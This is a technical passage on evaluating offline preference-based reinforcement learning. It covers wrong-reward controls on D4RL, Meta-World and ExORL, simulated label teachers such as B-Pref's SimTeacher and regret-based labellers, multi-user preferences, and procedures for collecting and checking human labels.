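The results of Li and colleagues on halfcheetah-medium-expert support the same conclusion. IQL scored 94.8 with the true reward and at most 70.8 with a wrong one. CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward and 81.2 with a reward of zero everywhere. The decision transformer scored 78.8 with the true reward and 78.3 with the negated one, possibly because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns. Researchers can therefore learn something about a reward model from IQL's score on this dataset, but not from the decision transformer's.

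When testing wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker falls, because otherwise falling would count as staying within the data. This changed the data as well as the reward, so they also tested the true reward with the same steps removed. ATAC and PSPI did about as well as before, but CQL's score on walker2d-medium dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, close to its 2.0 with zero rewards. CQL's drop on that dataset therefore comes almost entirely from the missing steps, though it looks like a strong dependence on the reward.

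Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, they tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the settings that scored best on the true task. Even an agent trained on zeros therefore got some help from the true reward. This is a reasonable way to find out how well an agent can do with a wrong reward, but it overstates how well one would do when the true reward is unavailable.

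### Datasets built to need a reward

Choi and colleagues recorded new data in Meta-World for their method LiRE. For each of eight tasks, they trained three agents online with the true reward, stopped when the agents succeeded about half the time, and kept all of the agents' experience. They call these datasets medium-replay, after D4RL's. The final success rates ranged from 32% for Sweep to 78% for Lever Pull because they measured success only every 50,000 steps.

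They then ran their own wrong-reward control, training IQL on zeros, random numbers and negated rewards. The table shows the best result from these three next to results for the true reward, a plain reward model (one network design fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula) and LiRE. All use IQL to train the policy, and both preference methods had 500 simulated labels.

| Success rate (%) | True reward | Best wrong reward | Plain reward model | LiRE |
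|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Box Close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Dial Turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| Sweep Into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Lever Pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 |

On every task, training with the true reward scores at least 54 points higher than training with the best wrong reward, so these datasets leave plenty of room to show whether a reward model helps. The wrong rewards also provide a baseline for the plain model's scores. On Sweep Into, the plain model's success rate is 24.8%, almost the same as the 24.7% achieved with a wrong reward. On three of the eight tasks, the 500 labels made no useful difference to the plain model.

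Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods are rarely better than this plain model. They tested four earlier methods: Preference Transformer, which uses a more complex reward network; OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, which picks pairs by disagreement; and IPL and DPPO, which have no separate reward network. With 500 labels, these methods scored higher than the plain model in 14 of 32 comparisons, but by more than ten points in only five.

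LiRE does better for two reasons. First, it places each new segment in a ranked list by binary search, comparing it with segments already there. The finished list implies the order of many pairs that nobody compared, about 11 for every label. This assumes that a labeller who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Second, LiRE replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear function, which widens the gaps between high rewards. That change alone raised the plain model from 9.6% to 36.9% on Button Press Topdown and from 24.8% to 49.7% on Sweep Into. On Sweep Into, adding the ranked lists gave no further improvement.

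These datasets were hard partly because the reward network was trained only briefly. When Choi and colleagues trained it for 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, the plain model rose to 32.9% on Button Press Topdown and to 25.4% on the version with a wall. It still scored well below the true reward on the first task, but was no longer at the level of the control.

Shin and colleagues had taken another approach, asking for behaviour that the data don't contain. They recorded 1,000 random episodes of a pole swinging freely on a cart. They then used preferences on these recordings to train one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it anticlockwise. The pole spun clockwise for 71 of 200 steps in the data and 128 under the clockwise policy. It spun anticlockwise for 72 steps in the data and 190 under the anticlockwise policy. Opposite tasks are a good built-in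 control because an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the reward can't do well on both.

### ExORL and a different ranking

Yang and colleagues avoid D4RL in their main experiments because of the survival instinct. They use ExORL, whose data come from agents that explored without any task reward. In the version they chose, the agents earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The 16 tasks cover four bodies: the cheetah, the walker, the quadruped and a point that moves around a plane. Because the agents did not explore with a particular task in mind, the same recordings can be used for both walking forwards and walking backwards.

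The table gives the average return over the four tasks for each body, with 2,000 simulated labels and five runs. FB-PbRL is Yang and colleagues' own method, which first learns a general description of the environment.

| Body | OPRL | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276.4 | 313.4 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 232.5 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 378.7 | 846.9 |
| Point mass | 337.5 | 102.3 | 570.8 |

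On the Meta-World data, LiRE had beaten OPRL on seven of eight tasks with 500 labels. On ExORL, it leads only on the cheetah and falls far behind on the quadruped and the point mass. Several things changed at once, among them the bodies, the number of labels and the quality of the data, so the reason isn't clear. But a claim that one of these two methods is better than the other needs to say on which data. (Anyone quoting cheetah averages from this table should recalculate them. For OPPO, another of the older methods, the paper prints 200.9, while its four results average 250.7. For the version of FB-PbRL without fine-tuning it prints 344.7 instead of 423.7.)

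The five older methods also have oddly similar scores on the walker tasks. On the walking task they scored 218.0, 219.6, 214.9, 214.3 and 199.1, and they are similarly close on the other three. These methods use labels in very different ways, so we would expect more spread if the labels were limiting them. The offline algorithms may be unable to get more out of such data. Training the same algorithms with a reward of zero everywhere, and again with the true reward, would show whether that is so. If they also scored about 210 with zero reward, we could learn nothing about preference learning by comparing the five methods.

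### Whether to keep using D4RL

Papers from 2026 still use D4RL. Yang and colleagues had good reason to leave it, but they return to it for their test with human labels. Two of the three datasets in that test show D4RL's robot hand turning a pen, with human labels from Preference Transformer. On these, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and 89.0, DPPO 76.3 and 75.1, and LiRE 4.5 and 14.4. LiRE scores poorly because it needs to compare each segment with several others, which a fixed set of labels doesn't allow.

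Two good reasons to keep D4RL are its existing human labels, which would take time and money to replace, and the years of earlier results on it. Some of its datasets also pass the test with certain algorithms, such as the mazes with AWR or halfcheetah-medium-expert with IQL.

Li and colleagues point out that in fields like robotics and medicine, qualified people usually collect the data and step in before something goes wrong, so these data have a positive bias too. Hopper-medium may therefore be more representative of them than the experience of an agent that explored at random. This makes it useful for testing whether a whole system will work, when it doesn't matter much whether the labels or the data produced the score. But a paper about a new way to learn rewards needs to show that the labels made the difference, and a high score on hopper-medium is not evidence of that. In Shin and colleagues'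 own results, for example, OPRL gets 103% of the true-reward score on halfcheetah-medium, where a constant reward gets 97% on the same scale.

D4RL is therefore still usable if papers report the scores obtained by training with wrong rewards alongside the method's own scores. Newer datasets require the same comparison, because the reward may matter for one algorithm but not for another on the same dataset.

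### How to run a wrong-reward control

1. **Fix the dataset and the offline algorithm.** Use the same version of the data, the same preprocessing and the same algorithm as in the main experiment. A published control with AWR does not cover an experiment with IQL.
2. **Train on the true reward.** If this does not clearly beat both a random policy and behaviour cloning, the experiment has little room to show that a learned reward helps. Choose another dataset or algorithm.
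3. **Train on wrong rewards.** Use zeros, a constant, random numbers and the negated true reward. Zeros show how far imitation and pessimism go by themselves. If episodes can end early, run both a positive and a negative constant. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5 and so act much like a positive constant; drawing them from −0.5 to 0.5 avoids this. The negated reward is the hardest test, since it favours the opposite of the task.
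4. **Change nothing but the reward.** Leave the markers for the end of an episode as they are. If some steps have to go, remove them from the true-reward runs as well. Tune all versions in the same way, and say whether the tuning used the true reward.
5. **Compare the true reward with the best wrong one.** Calculate the degradation percentage and publish the returns behind it. Set the cut-off before looking at the results. The 20% of Shin and colleagues is a convention, and a dataset at 21% leaves little space to separate five methods.
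6. **Put the best wrong-reward score in the results table.** A preference method has to beat this score before its labels can take any credit. On Sweep Into, for example, 54.1 points separate the true reward from the best wrong one. The plain reward model covers almost none of that distance, and LiRE covers 45% of it.

The control needs computing time but no preference labels. Li and colleagues report about 5.5 hours per run on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. At that rate, five runs for each of five rewards would take roughly 140 machine-hours per dataset, and the runs can be done in parallel.

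## Simulating the person who gives the labels

Most papers use an oracle teacher to compare pairs of segments. It always picks the segment with the higher hidden return. The oracle is popular largely because it is fast and cheap, but it also makes no mistakes, so when an agent fails, the developer can rule out labelling errors. It can also label any pair. This matters for methods that choose their own pairs during training, because a fixed set of human labels doesn't cover pairs that nobody has labelled. Yang and colleagues therefore left two such methods, OPRL and CLARIFY, out of their test on recorded human labels.

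The most obvious difference between the oracle and a person is that the oracle always prefers the segment with the higher return, however small the gap. If one segment collects 20.00 and the other 20.01, it prefers the second. In Lee and colleagues' formula for the oracle in B-Pref, even an exact tie counts as a preference for the second segment. On a task with sparse rewards, where most returns are zero, this rule would produce many arbitrary labels.

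### SimTeacher, line by line

To get labels with some human weaknesses, Lee and colleagues wrote SimTeacher, a short program with five settings. It handles each pair as follows:

1. If neither segment's return reaches the skip threshold, the teacher gives no label. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the two returns differ by less than the tie threshold, the label is "equal".
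3. Otherwise the teacher draws a preference at random, and the better segment has the better chance.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher swaps the result, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The chances in step 3 come from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,[G(\sigma^1)-G(\sigma^2)]\right)},\qquad G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

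Here $r$ is the task reward and $H$ is the segment length. With $\beta=0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches an oracle. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 imitates a short memory. At $\gamma=0.9$, the last timestep has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on, so the last ten timesteps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. Steps 1 and 2 use the ordinary return whatever the value of $\gamma$.

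B-Pref has six standard teachers. One is the oracle, and the other five each change one thing about it. Suppose the first segment earns rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the second earns 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15. Their returns are 1.60 and 1.65.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | second |
| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | second with a probability of 51%, first with 49% |
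| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | second with a probability of 90%, first with 10% |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | first (1.531 against 1.410) |
| Equal | tie threshold, here 0.1 | equal |
| Skip | skip threshold, here 2 | none |

The values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are the published ones. B-Pref has no fixed thresholds, because tasks differ in the size of their rewards. It sets both thresholds to a tenth of what the current policy collects, on average, over a segment:

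$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the policy's average return. For a walker that averages 400 per episode, the threshold is 0.1 × 50/1,000 × 400 = 2. The Skip teacher then discards a pair only if both segments earn less than 2 out of a possible 50, which is far below the agent's usual level. The threshold of 2 in the table is much stricter. A policy averaging 0.5 per step would have a threshold of 0.15 on three-step segments, so the Equal teacher would still call the pair a tie, but the Skip teacher would go on to label it.

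Because the thresholds rise with the policy's average return, a method that learns quickly gets coarser labels than one that learns slowly, even in the same experiment. Early in training, when the agent earns almost no reward, the Equal teacher gives a preference on nearly every pair whose returns differ. Once a walker's average return reaches 900, the teacher treats any difference below 4.5 as a tie.

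The meaning of $\beta=1$ also varies from task to task. The error rate depends on the difference in return, so multiplying the task reward by ten makes the same teacher more accurate. For example, Meta-World's pick-and-place reward has two versions, which give about 1,200 and 10 per step at success. If the rewards of two 25-step segments differ at every step by 0.5% of that level, their returns differ by 150 with the larger rewards, and a teacher with $\beta=1$ practically never picks the worse one. With the smaller rewards, the returns differ by 1.25 and the teacher picks the worse segment 22% of the time.

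Stoc mislabels mainly pairs with similar returns, while Mistake mislabels 10% of all pairs, including those in which one walker strides along and the other lies on the floor. Their error rates are equal when the returns differ by about 2.2, and Mistake's is higher when the difference is larger.

### What happened to PEBBLE and PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with all six teachers on B-Pref's four tasks, with ten runs per setting. PrefPPO is their update of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, built on PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from recent experience. PEBBLE keeps all its experience and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the learned reward changes. Both used the same initial exploration phase and the same rule for choosing pairs. Scores are relative to those of an agent trained on the task reward, except in the two robot-arm tasks, where they are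 success rates.

PEBBLE did better in most cases, with its largest leads on the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, whose firm preferences are always correct, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward network on (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0) so that a wrong label does less damage. Smoothing made little difference on the walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 labels.

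On the quadruped, their hardest walking task, labels with ties and skips led to better results than the oracle's perfect labels. A likely reason is that the oracle gives only the order of two segments. When it ranks a return of 1.65 above one of 1.60, the loss keeps pushing the two sums of learned reward apart, just as it would for 40 and 5. A tie trains the network to keep the sums close, so it adds information about the size of the difference.

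Knox and colleagues give an example in which ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. An agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that earns a prize half the time and −10 otherwise. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should not. An oracle ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so even an unlimited number of its labels can't show whether the agent should gamble. A teacher with a tie threshold of 10 would distinguish the two cases, because it would treat 9 and 0 as equal but not 11 and 0. In principle, a noisy teacher's labels could also distinguish them. With $\beta=1$, the teacher prefers the safe result to the prize about once in 60,000 labels if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9.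 No experiment collects enough labels to use this difference, but with smaller rewards the error rates become informative after far fewer labels.

With the Equal teacher and 2,000 labels on the quadruped, rules that chose pairs the reward network was unsure about produced more ties than random selection, but their agents earned higher returns. A high share of ties therefore does not mean that a method has wasted its labels.

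### Thresholds and noise rates as choices of the evaluator

The evaluator's choice of tie threshold also affects which method wins. In their Meta-World experiments, Choi and colleagues call two 25-step segments equal if their returns differ by less than 12.5. Following B-Pref's rule, they set this threshold at a tenth of a middling policy's return over 25 steps. Rewards run from 0 to 10 per step and such a policy averages 5, which gives 0.1 × 25 × 5 = 12.5. They keep the threshold fixed for the whole dataset.

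LiRE, which sorts segments into ranked lists, did better with smaller thresholds for calling two segments tied. With a threshold of 25 on Button Press Topdown, it did no better than a plain reward model using the same linear formula. This makes sense because a wide threshold puts many segments in the same rank, so the list implies fewer preferences beyond those the labeller gave. On B-Pref's quadruped task, however, ties helped PEBBLE. A wide threshold can therefore make a test easier or harder depending on the method, and a comparison made at one threshold may not hold at another.

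Yang and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.05, half of B-Pref's, and multiply it by the average return of a segment in the dataset instead of the current policy's. They allow no ties in the maze tasks, where a point has to reach a goal, because the rewards are so sparse that even a tiny threshold would make nearly every pair a tie. The learner therefore gets a firm preference for each pair, but many of these preferences must rest on differences that a person would not notice.

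Noise rates are even harder to compare, because the same percentage can mean different things. Choi and colleagues reverse a firm preference with probability $p$ and turn a tie into a firm preference with the same probability. Yang and colleagues also alter labels with a given probability, but they replace a firm preference with either its opposite or a tie. If the two replacements are equally likely, 20% noise reverses only about 10% of the firm preferences. The other 10% become ties, which have no term in their preference loss. A method that still works at 20% noise in one paper may therefore have had an easier test than one that works at 20% in another.

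In both papers, the proposed method tolerated wrong labels well. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the labels and found that LiRE's performance fell less than the plain model's. On Lever Pull, LiRE had a higher success rate with 30% of labels reversed than the plain model had with none. This is a little surprising, since a wrong answer during the sorting puts a segment in the wrong place, which makes several of the implied preferences wrong. The performance of FB-PbRL, Yang and colleagues' method, declined gradually on the quadruped and was still ahead of the earlier methods at 20%.

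Random reversals may also be the easiest errors for an algorithm to tolerate. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* models teachers whose errors depend on what the segments contain, such as the size of some feature, the similarity of the two segments or the gap between them. It finds that these errors can be harder to detect for an algorithm designed to filter out uniform noise. A random error tends to contradict other labels about similar behaviour, but if a teacher always undervalues fast movement, for example, its errors agree with each other and look like a preference for slow movement.

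It would help if papers stated how many labels differ from the oracle's, whatever caused the difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They draw one of B-Pref's five kinds of error for each label and report that the lower noise setting changed 16% of the labels and the higher one 28%.

### When teacher and learner share a theory

With $\beta=1$ and every other weakness switched off, SimTeacher uses the same formula that most learners fit, so the learner only has to find the reward. Lee and colleagues rightly point out that their algorithms get no information about what kind of errors the teacher makes, but the learner's assumption that the teacher compares summed rewards is still correct in five of the six cases. The exception is Myopic, which also sums the task reward but weights the steps unequally.

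Such a test shows whether a method can recover a reward from comparisons of summed rewards. A method that fails it is unlikely to work with people. But the test favours methods that assume teachers compare sums, even when noise is added to the labels. A learner can average out random errors over many labels, but more labels don't help if the teacher judges by something the learner's formula leaves out.

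### Teachers that judge by regret

Knox and colleagues propose the main rival theory, that people judge a segment by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible play. They illustrate it with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

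Regret can change the label for the pair in the table too. Suppose both segments start in states from which the best possible return is 12. The first ends well placed, with 10 still obtainable, and the second ends badly placed, with 8. The regrets are

$$12-(1.60+10)=0.40\qquad\text{and}\qquad 12-(1.65+8)=2.35.$$

With a difference of 1.95, the logistic formula gives an 88% chance that the teacher picks the first segment. The Myopic teacher also picks it, but only because the segment's last reward is high, as this teacher has no information about what happens after the segment ends.

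In environments with chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from actions instead of outcomes. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly from then on. An action's *advantage* is $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other, and a segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. In the gambling example, a prize of 11 makes the gamble the better action, so the teacher prefers both gambling segments to the safe one, including the one that lost. With a prize of 9, it prefers the safe segment. These labels therefore depend on which action is better on average, unlike the oracle's. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of regret-based labels always determines which policies are best, even without noise.

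Regret-based labels also depend on the reward's zero point, which the oracle's labels do not determine. In a maze with a time limit, leaving by the exit is the agent's best choice if every step gives a reward of −1 but a serious mistake if every step gives +1, so the regrets change with the sign.

People may not always judge this way. The theory assumes that a labeller can recognise good play, which is less plausible for tasks they don't understand. It also assumes that they would fault a bad decision that turned out well, such as buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

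Somebody has to solve the task before a program can give such labels. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues did this for six Meta-World tasks. For each task, they trained an agent with the task reward until it succeeded every time. They used its value estimates to calculate the regret of 64-step segments from 2,500 recorded episodes of another policy, which succeeded about half the time. Their method, CPL, assumes that labels follow regret. They compared it with P-IQL, which assumes that labels follow summed reward and fits a reward function to them.

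With 10,000 comparisons and body-state inputs, CPL did better than the other method on five of the six tasks. With image inputs and the same kind of labels, the two performed about equally on most tasks. When every segment was compared with every other, CPL did better on four of the six image tasks and tied on a fifth.

Simulated labels based on regret match CPL's theory and so may favour it, but they harm P-IQL less than one might expect. P-IQL treats the labels as if they came from summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake, in which a method learns the advantages and uses them as rewards. The best action always has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so a policy that maximises total advantage takes the best action every time. *Contrastive Preference Learning* includes a proof that the optimal policy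 stays the same, and argues that these labels should be easier for P-IQL to learn from.

I expect regret-based labels to be easier for any learner to use, since the teacher has already done the planning. With the task reward, an agent has to work out that moving the arm left now will allow a grasp twenty steps later. With regret-based labels, the advantage of moving left already includes that grasp, so the agent can take the action with the highest advantage at each step. A high score may therefore be due in large part to the agent that helped produce the labels, and it is not comparable with a score from an oracle that sums rewards.

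The fairest test trains both kinds of learner on both kinds of labels. If CPL beat P-IQL on regret-based labels but lost to it on summed-reward labels, the result would mostly reflect the choice of teacher. If one method won on both, the claim that it is better would be stronger. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox could move people's labels towards either theory through training, so neither teacher is the realistic one in general. Some newer work still favours one theory. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for example, repeats the criticism of summed reward and builds on CPL's regret-based formula.

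### Teachers with different tastes

Every teacher so far represents one person with one hidden reward. But a company that sells walking aids has many customers, some of whom will care most about stability and others about saving energy. Kim and colleagues simulate such a group with 30 users for each of four D4RL robots. A program rates each 50-step segment from 0 to 1 on three traits. For the hopper and walker2d, these are energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. For the halfcheetah and ant, they are stable posture, keeping direction and keeping to a target speed. Each user has three weights that add up to 1, and the user's score for a segment is the weighted average of its three ratings.

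These users label single segments rather than comparing pairs, marking a segment "good" if its score is above 0.5 and "bad" otherwise. For example, a hopper segment might be rated 0.9 for efficiency, 0.6 for posture and 0.2 for gait. A user who weights these at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the segment a score of 0.74 and labels it good. A user with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives it 0.35 and labels it bad. Neither user has made a mistake, but if a learner pools their labels, the labels contradict each other, much as a noisy teacher's would.

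When there are several users, each has their own hidden reward, so Kim and colleagues score the policy serving each user by that user's reward. They summarise the 30 results with the mean, the mean of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is uneven. Their method, PREC, sorts users into two, three or five groups and trains one policy per group. They compare it with a single policy for everyone, a separate policy for each user, and three earlier methods for learning from several people. Each user gives 50 labels for the hopper and walker2d and 100 for the other two robots.

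With three or five groups and noise-free labels, PREC had the highest values on all three measures for every robot, and this largely held with noisy labels. Training a separate policy for each user worked less well because each policy had so few labels to learn from, as did training a single policy for all users, because their labels conflicted.

The mean alone would hide a lot. Averaged over the three group sizes, PREC's mean score on the Ant was 0.468, but the worst-off 30% of users got only 0.165. On walker2d the corresponding figures were 0.577 and 0.481, so satisfaction was much more even. (One figure for the Ant must be wrong. For a version of PREC without two of its components, the paper prints a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413, and a geometric mean can't be the larger of the two.)

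These users are a harder test than B-Pref's teachers in one respect, because regular gait is a property of a whole stretch of movement, and a learner that assigns a reward to each step may be unable to reproduce their scores exactly. They are an easy test in another respect, because all 30 score movement on the same three traits and differ only in the weights, which suits a method that looks for groups of similar users. Real customers might care about a trait that no one else considers, or apply a stricter standard than 0.5. Giving some simulated users a fourth trait, or each user a different cut-off, would show how far PREC depends on this uniformity. A wrong-reward control would also be useful, because two-fifths of the recordings come from D4RL's expert datasets, and a policy that merely imitates them may already satisfy many of the users.

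## Collecting labels from people and from AI models

Collecting labels from people takes more preparation than using a simulated teacher, which needs only a reward function and a few settings. People need instructions, clips to watch and answers to choose from, and the experimenter needs a way to find bad labels. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe a complete procedure in *Uni-RLHF*, which consists of a labelling platform, a public collection of labels for 30 tasks, and a set of offline algorithms trained on those labels.

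### What the labeller sees

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, to compare pairs of clips. Each labeller watched two clips side by side and answered "left", "right" or "equal". Labellers couldn't skip a pair, as B-Pref's Skip teacher can, so "equal" could mean either that both clips were equally good or that nothing useful happened in either.

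The collection has 2,000 pairs for each of 29 tasks and 4,000 for the Control Suite's walker. Clips last 4 seconds (200 steps) for D4RL's running robots and ant mazes, 3.3 seconds for the robot hand and simulated driving, and 2 seconds for Atari. Playing all 62,000 pairs once would take 60 hours. Christiano and colleagues' estimate of 5,000 labels in five hours allows 3.6 seconds per label, which isn't enough to watch one 4-second clip. Timing a few dozen labels on the clips to be used is a better way to plan a collection than borrowing a rate from another experiment.

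Longer clips let people see how a stumble ends, but the reward network then has to learn which of the 200 steps decided the answer. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argue that people give more weight to remarkable moments than to other steps. They replace the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. If labellers reject a clip because of one slip, the network can put most of the weight on that slip.

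### What the instructions ask for

For D4RL's walker2d, the goal in the labelling instructions is to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. Labellers should prefer a robot that walks normally to one that slips, walks on one leg or is about to fall, even if the normal walker has travelled less far. If both robots walk normally, labellers should prefer the one that has travelled further. A reward based mostly on forward speed could rank the same clips in the opposite order, so some mismatches between these labels and the task reward come from the instructions rather than from careless labelling.

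The Atari instructions have the opposite effect. Labellers first play each game for at least ten minutes. For Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert, they are then instructed to prefer the clip with the higher score. Labels that match the game score show that labellers followed the instructions, but not what they would have preferred without them.

Even detailed rules don't cover every case. In the straight-road driving task, a car is better if it is faster by more than 3 metres per second, and labellers may answer "equal" if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. No rule applies if neither car finishes or crashes, both stay in the right lane and one is faster by 1 metre per second. Labellers must then rely on the general goal of arriving quickly and safely. The lower limit is also hard to judge by eye, since a difference of 0.2 metres per second adds up to only 67 centimetres over the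 clip.

Hatgis-Kessell and Knox found that the wording of the question changes the labels people give, so readers need the exact instructions to interpret a set of human labels. Yuan and colleagues print their instructions in full.

### Finding bad labels

Yuan and colleagues gave labellers five worked examples per task, with an explanation of each answer. They mixed in some pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded labels when accuracy on these pairs was too low. They also checked the labels during labelling and rewrote the task description where people had misunderstood it.

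To test the procedure, the researchers acted as the experts and labelled 300 segments of a left-turn driving task. Five crowd workers labelled 100 each under three conditions. Workers who saw the examples were more accurate than those who saw only the task description. With the filter added, agreement with the experts reached 98%.

This is a good result, but it comes from one task with unusually clear criteria: it is easy to see whether a car reaches the end or crashes. It would be risky to assume 98% for the walker, where labellers have to decide whether a gait looks normal. The filter also selects labellers who agree with the experts. This is useful if each pair has a right answer, but if people want different things from the robot, it removes everyone whose preferences differ from the experts'.

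### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

When several people label the same pairs, the experimenter can measure how far they agree with one another. Simple percentages can mislead here because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Suppose three people label five pairs:

| Pair | Left | Equal | Right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
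| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The last column is the share of two-person combinations that gave the same answer. With $n$ labellers, of whom $n_{ij}$ gave answer $j$ to pair $i$, it is

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}^2-n}{n(n-1)}.$$

For pair B this gives (4 + 1 − 3)/6 = 0.33. The average over the five pairs is $\bar P=0.533$. Of the 15 answers, 6 are "left", 2 "equal" and 7 "right". If people answered at random with these frequencies, two of them would agree with probability $P_e=0.4^2+0.133^2+0.467^2=0.396$. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the labellers achieved:

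$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.533-0.396}{1-0.396}=0.23.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These labellers agree 53% of the time, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Early in online training, labellers may answer "equal" 90% of the time, with the rest split evenly between left and right. Chance agreement is then 81.5%, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.19.

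Kappa counts all disagreements equally, but in preference learning "left" against "right" is worse than "left" against "equal", so it helps to report how often labellers chose opposite clips. A low kappa may only mean that the clips were very similar. Labellers can also agree on wrong labels if they all misread the instructions in the same way, so a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right.

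Measuring agreement requires more than one person to label the same pair, which leaves fewer labels for other pairs. If each labeller is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. A set of 2,000 labels therefore covers either 2,000 pairs at 80% accuracy or about 667 pairs at about 90%. A sensible compromise is to have several people label perhaps 100 of the pairs, which is enough for a rough estimate of kappa, and one person label each of the others.

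### What a few hundred labels can support

Many human experiments in PbRL are much smaller than *Uni-RLHF*. Shin and colleagues ran a pilot study in which six people each labelled 100 pairs from D4RL's medium maze. Their reward networks could not update quickly enough between questions, so they collected all the answers first and then trained on 15 of them, chosen at random. Returns for the six people ranged from 116.3 to 123.2, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and about 30 to 35 for zero and constant rewards. All six returns were far above the last two, which is enough to show that labels from newcomers can teach this task.

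The same pilot can't show how best to choose which pairs to ask about. When Shin and colleagues pooled all 600 labels, choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks led to a return of 122.6, against 122.5 for random selection, yet they describe the disagreement rule as the best performer. On the labels of individual people, random selection was slightly better on average, at 119.8 against 117.3. The amount of labelling in the experiment also depends on whether one counts questions answered or labels used, since each person answered 100 questions for every 15 that the learner used.

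All six participants also succeeded in teaching a ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise. In the main experiment, one of the researchers had given the labels for this behaviour. A researcher knows exactly which behaviour the labels should produce, so such an experiment shows that the algorithm works with clear and consistent answers from a person, but not that the instructions would make sense to anybody else. Shin and colleagues planned to release the datasets for this and their other custom behaviours.

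LiRE's only human test has the same limitation. One of its developers gave 600 labels for a button-pressing task in Meta-World, 200 for each of three ways of choosing pairs. With the linear reward formula, the success rate was 43.3% for independent pairs, 74.1% for an earlier method that builds short ranked lists, and 90.7% for LiRE. The differences are large, but the labeller had an interest in the outcome and could probably tell the methods apart, because LiRE shows the same new segment several times in a row. Using a labeller from outside the project would have made the evidence much stronger with little extra effort.

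The labels from *Preference Transformer* have stayed in use longer. Yang and colleagues reused its 100 labelled pairs for the robot-hand task Adroit Pen. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reused the hopper-medium-replay labels in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* because simulated labels had not worked for that dataset. Kim, Park and colleagues had trained three kinds of reward network on the same human labels, with eight runs each. On hopper-medium-replay, their transformer scored 84.5 (standard deviation 4.1) and a plain reward network scored 11.6 (standard deviation 30.3).

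These standard deviations measure how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it would vary with another labeller, because all eight runs used the same labels. To test whether the transformer's lead holds for people in general, an experimenter would have to collect a second set of labels from someone else and train on each set separately.

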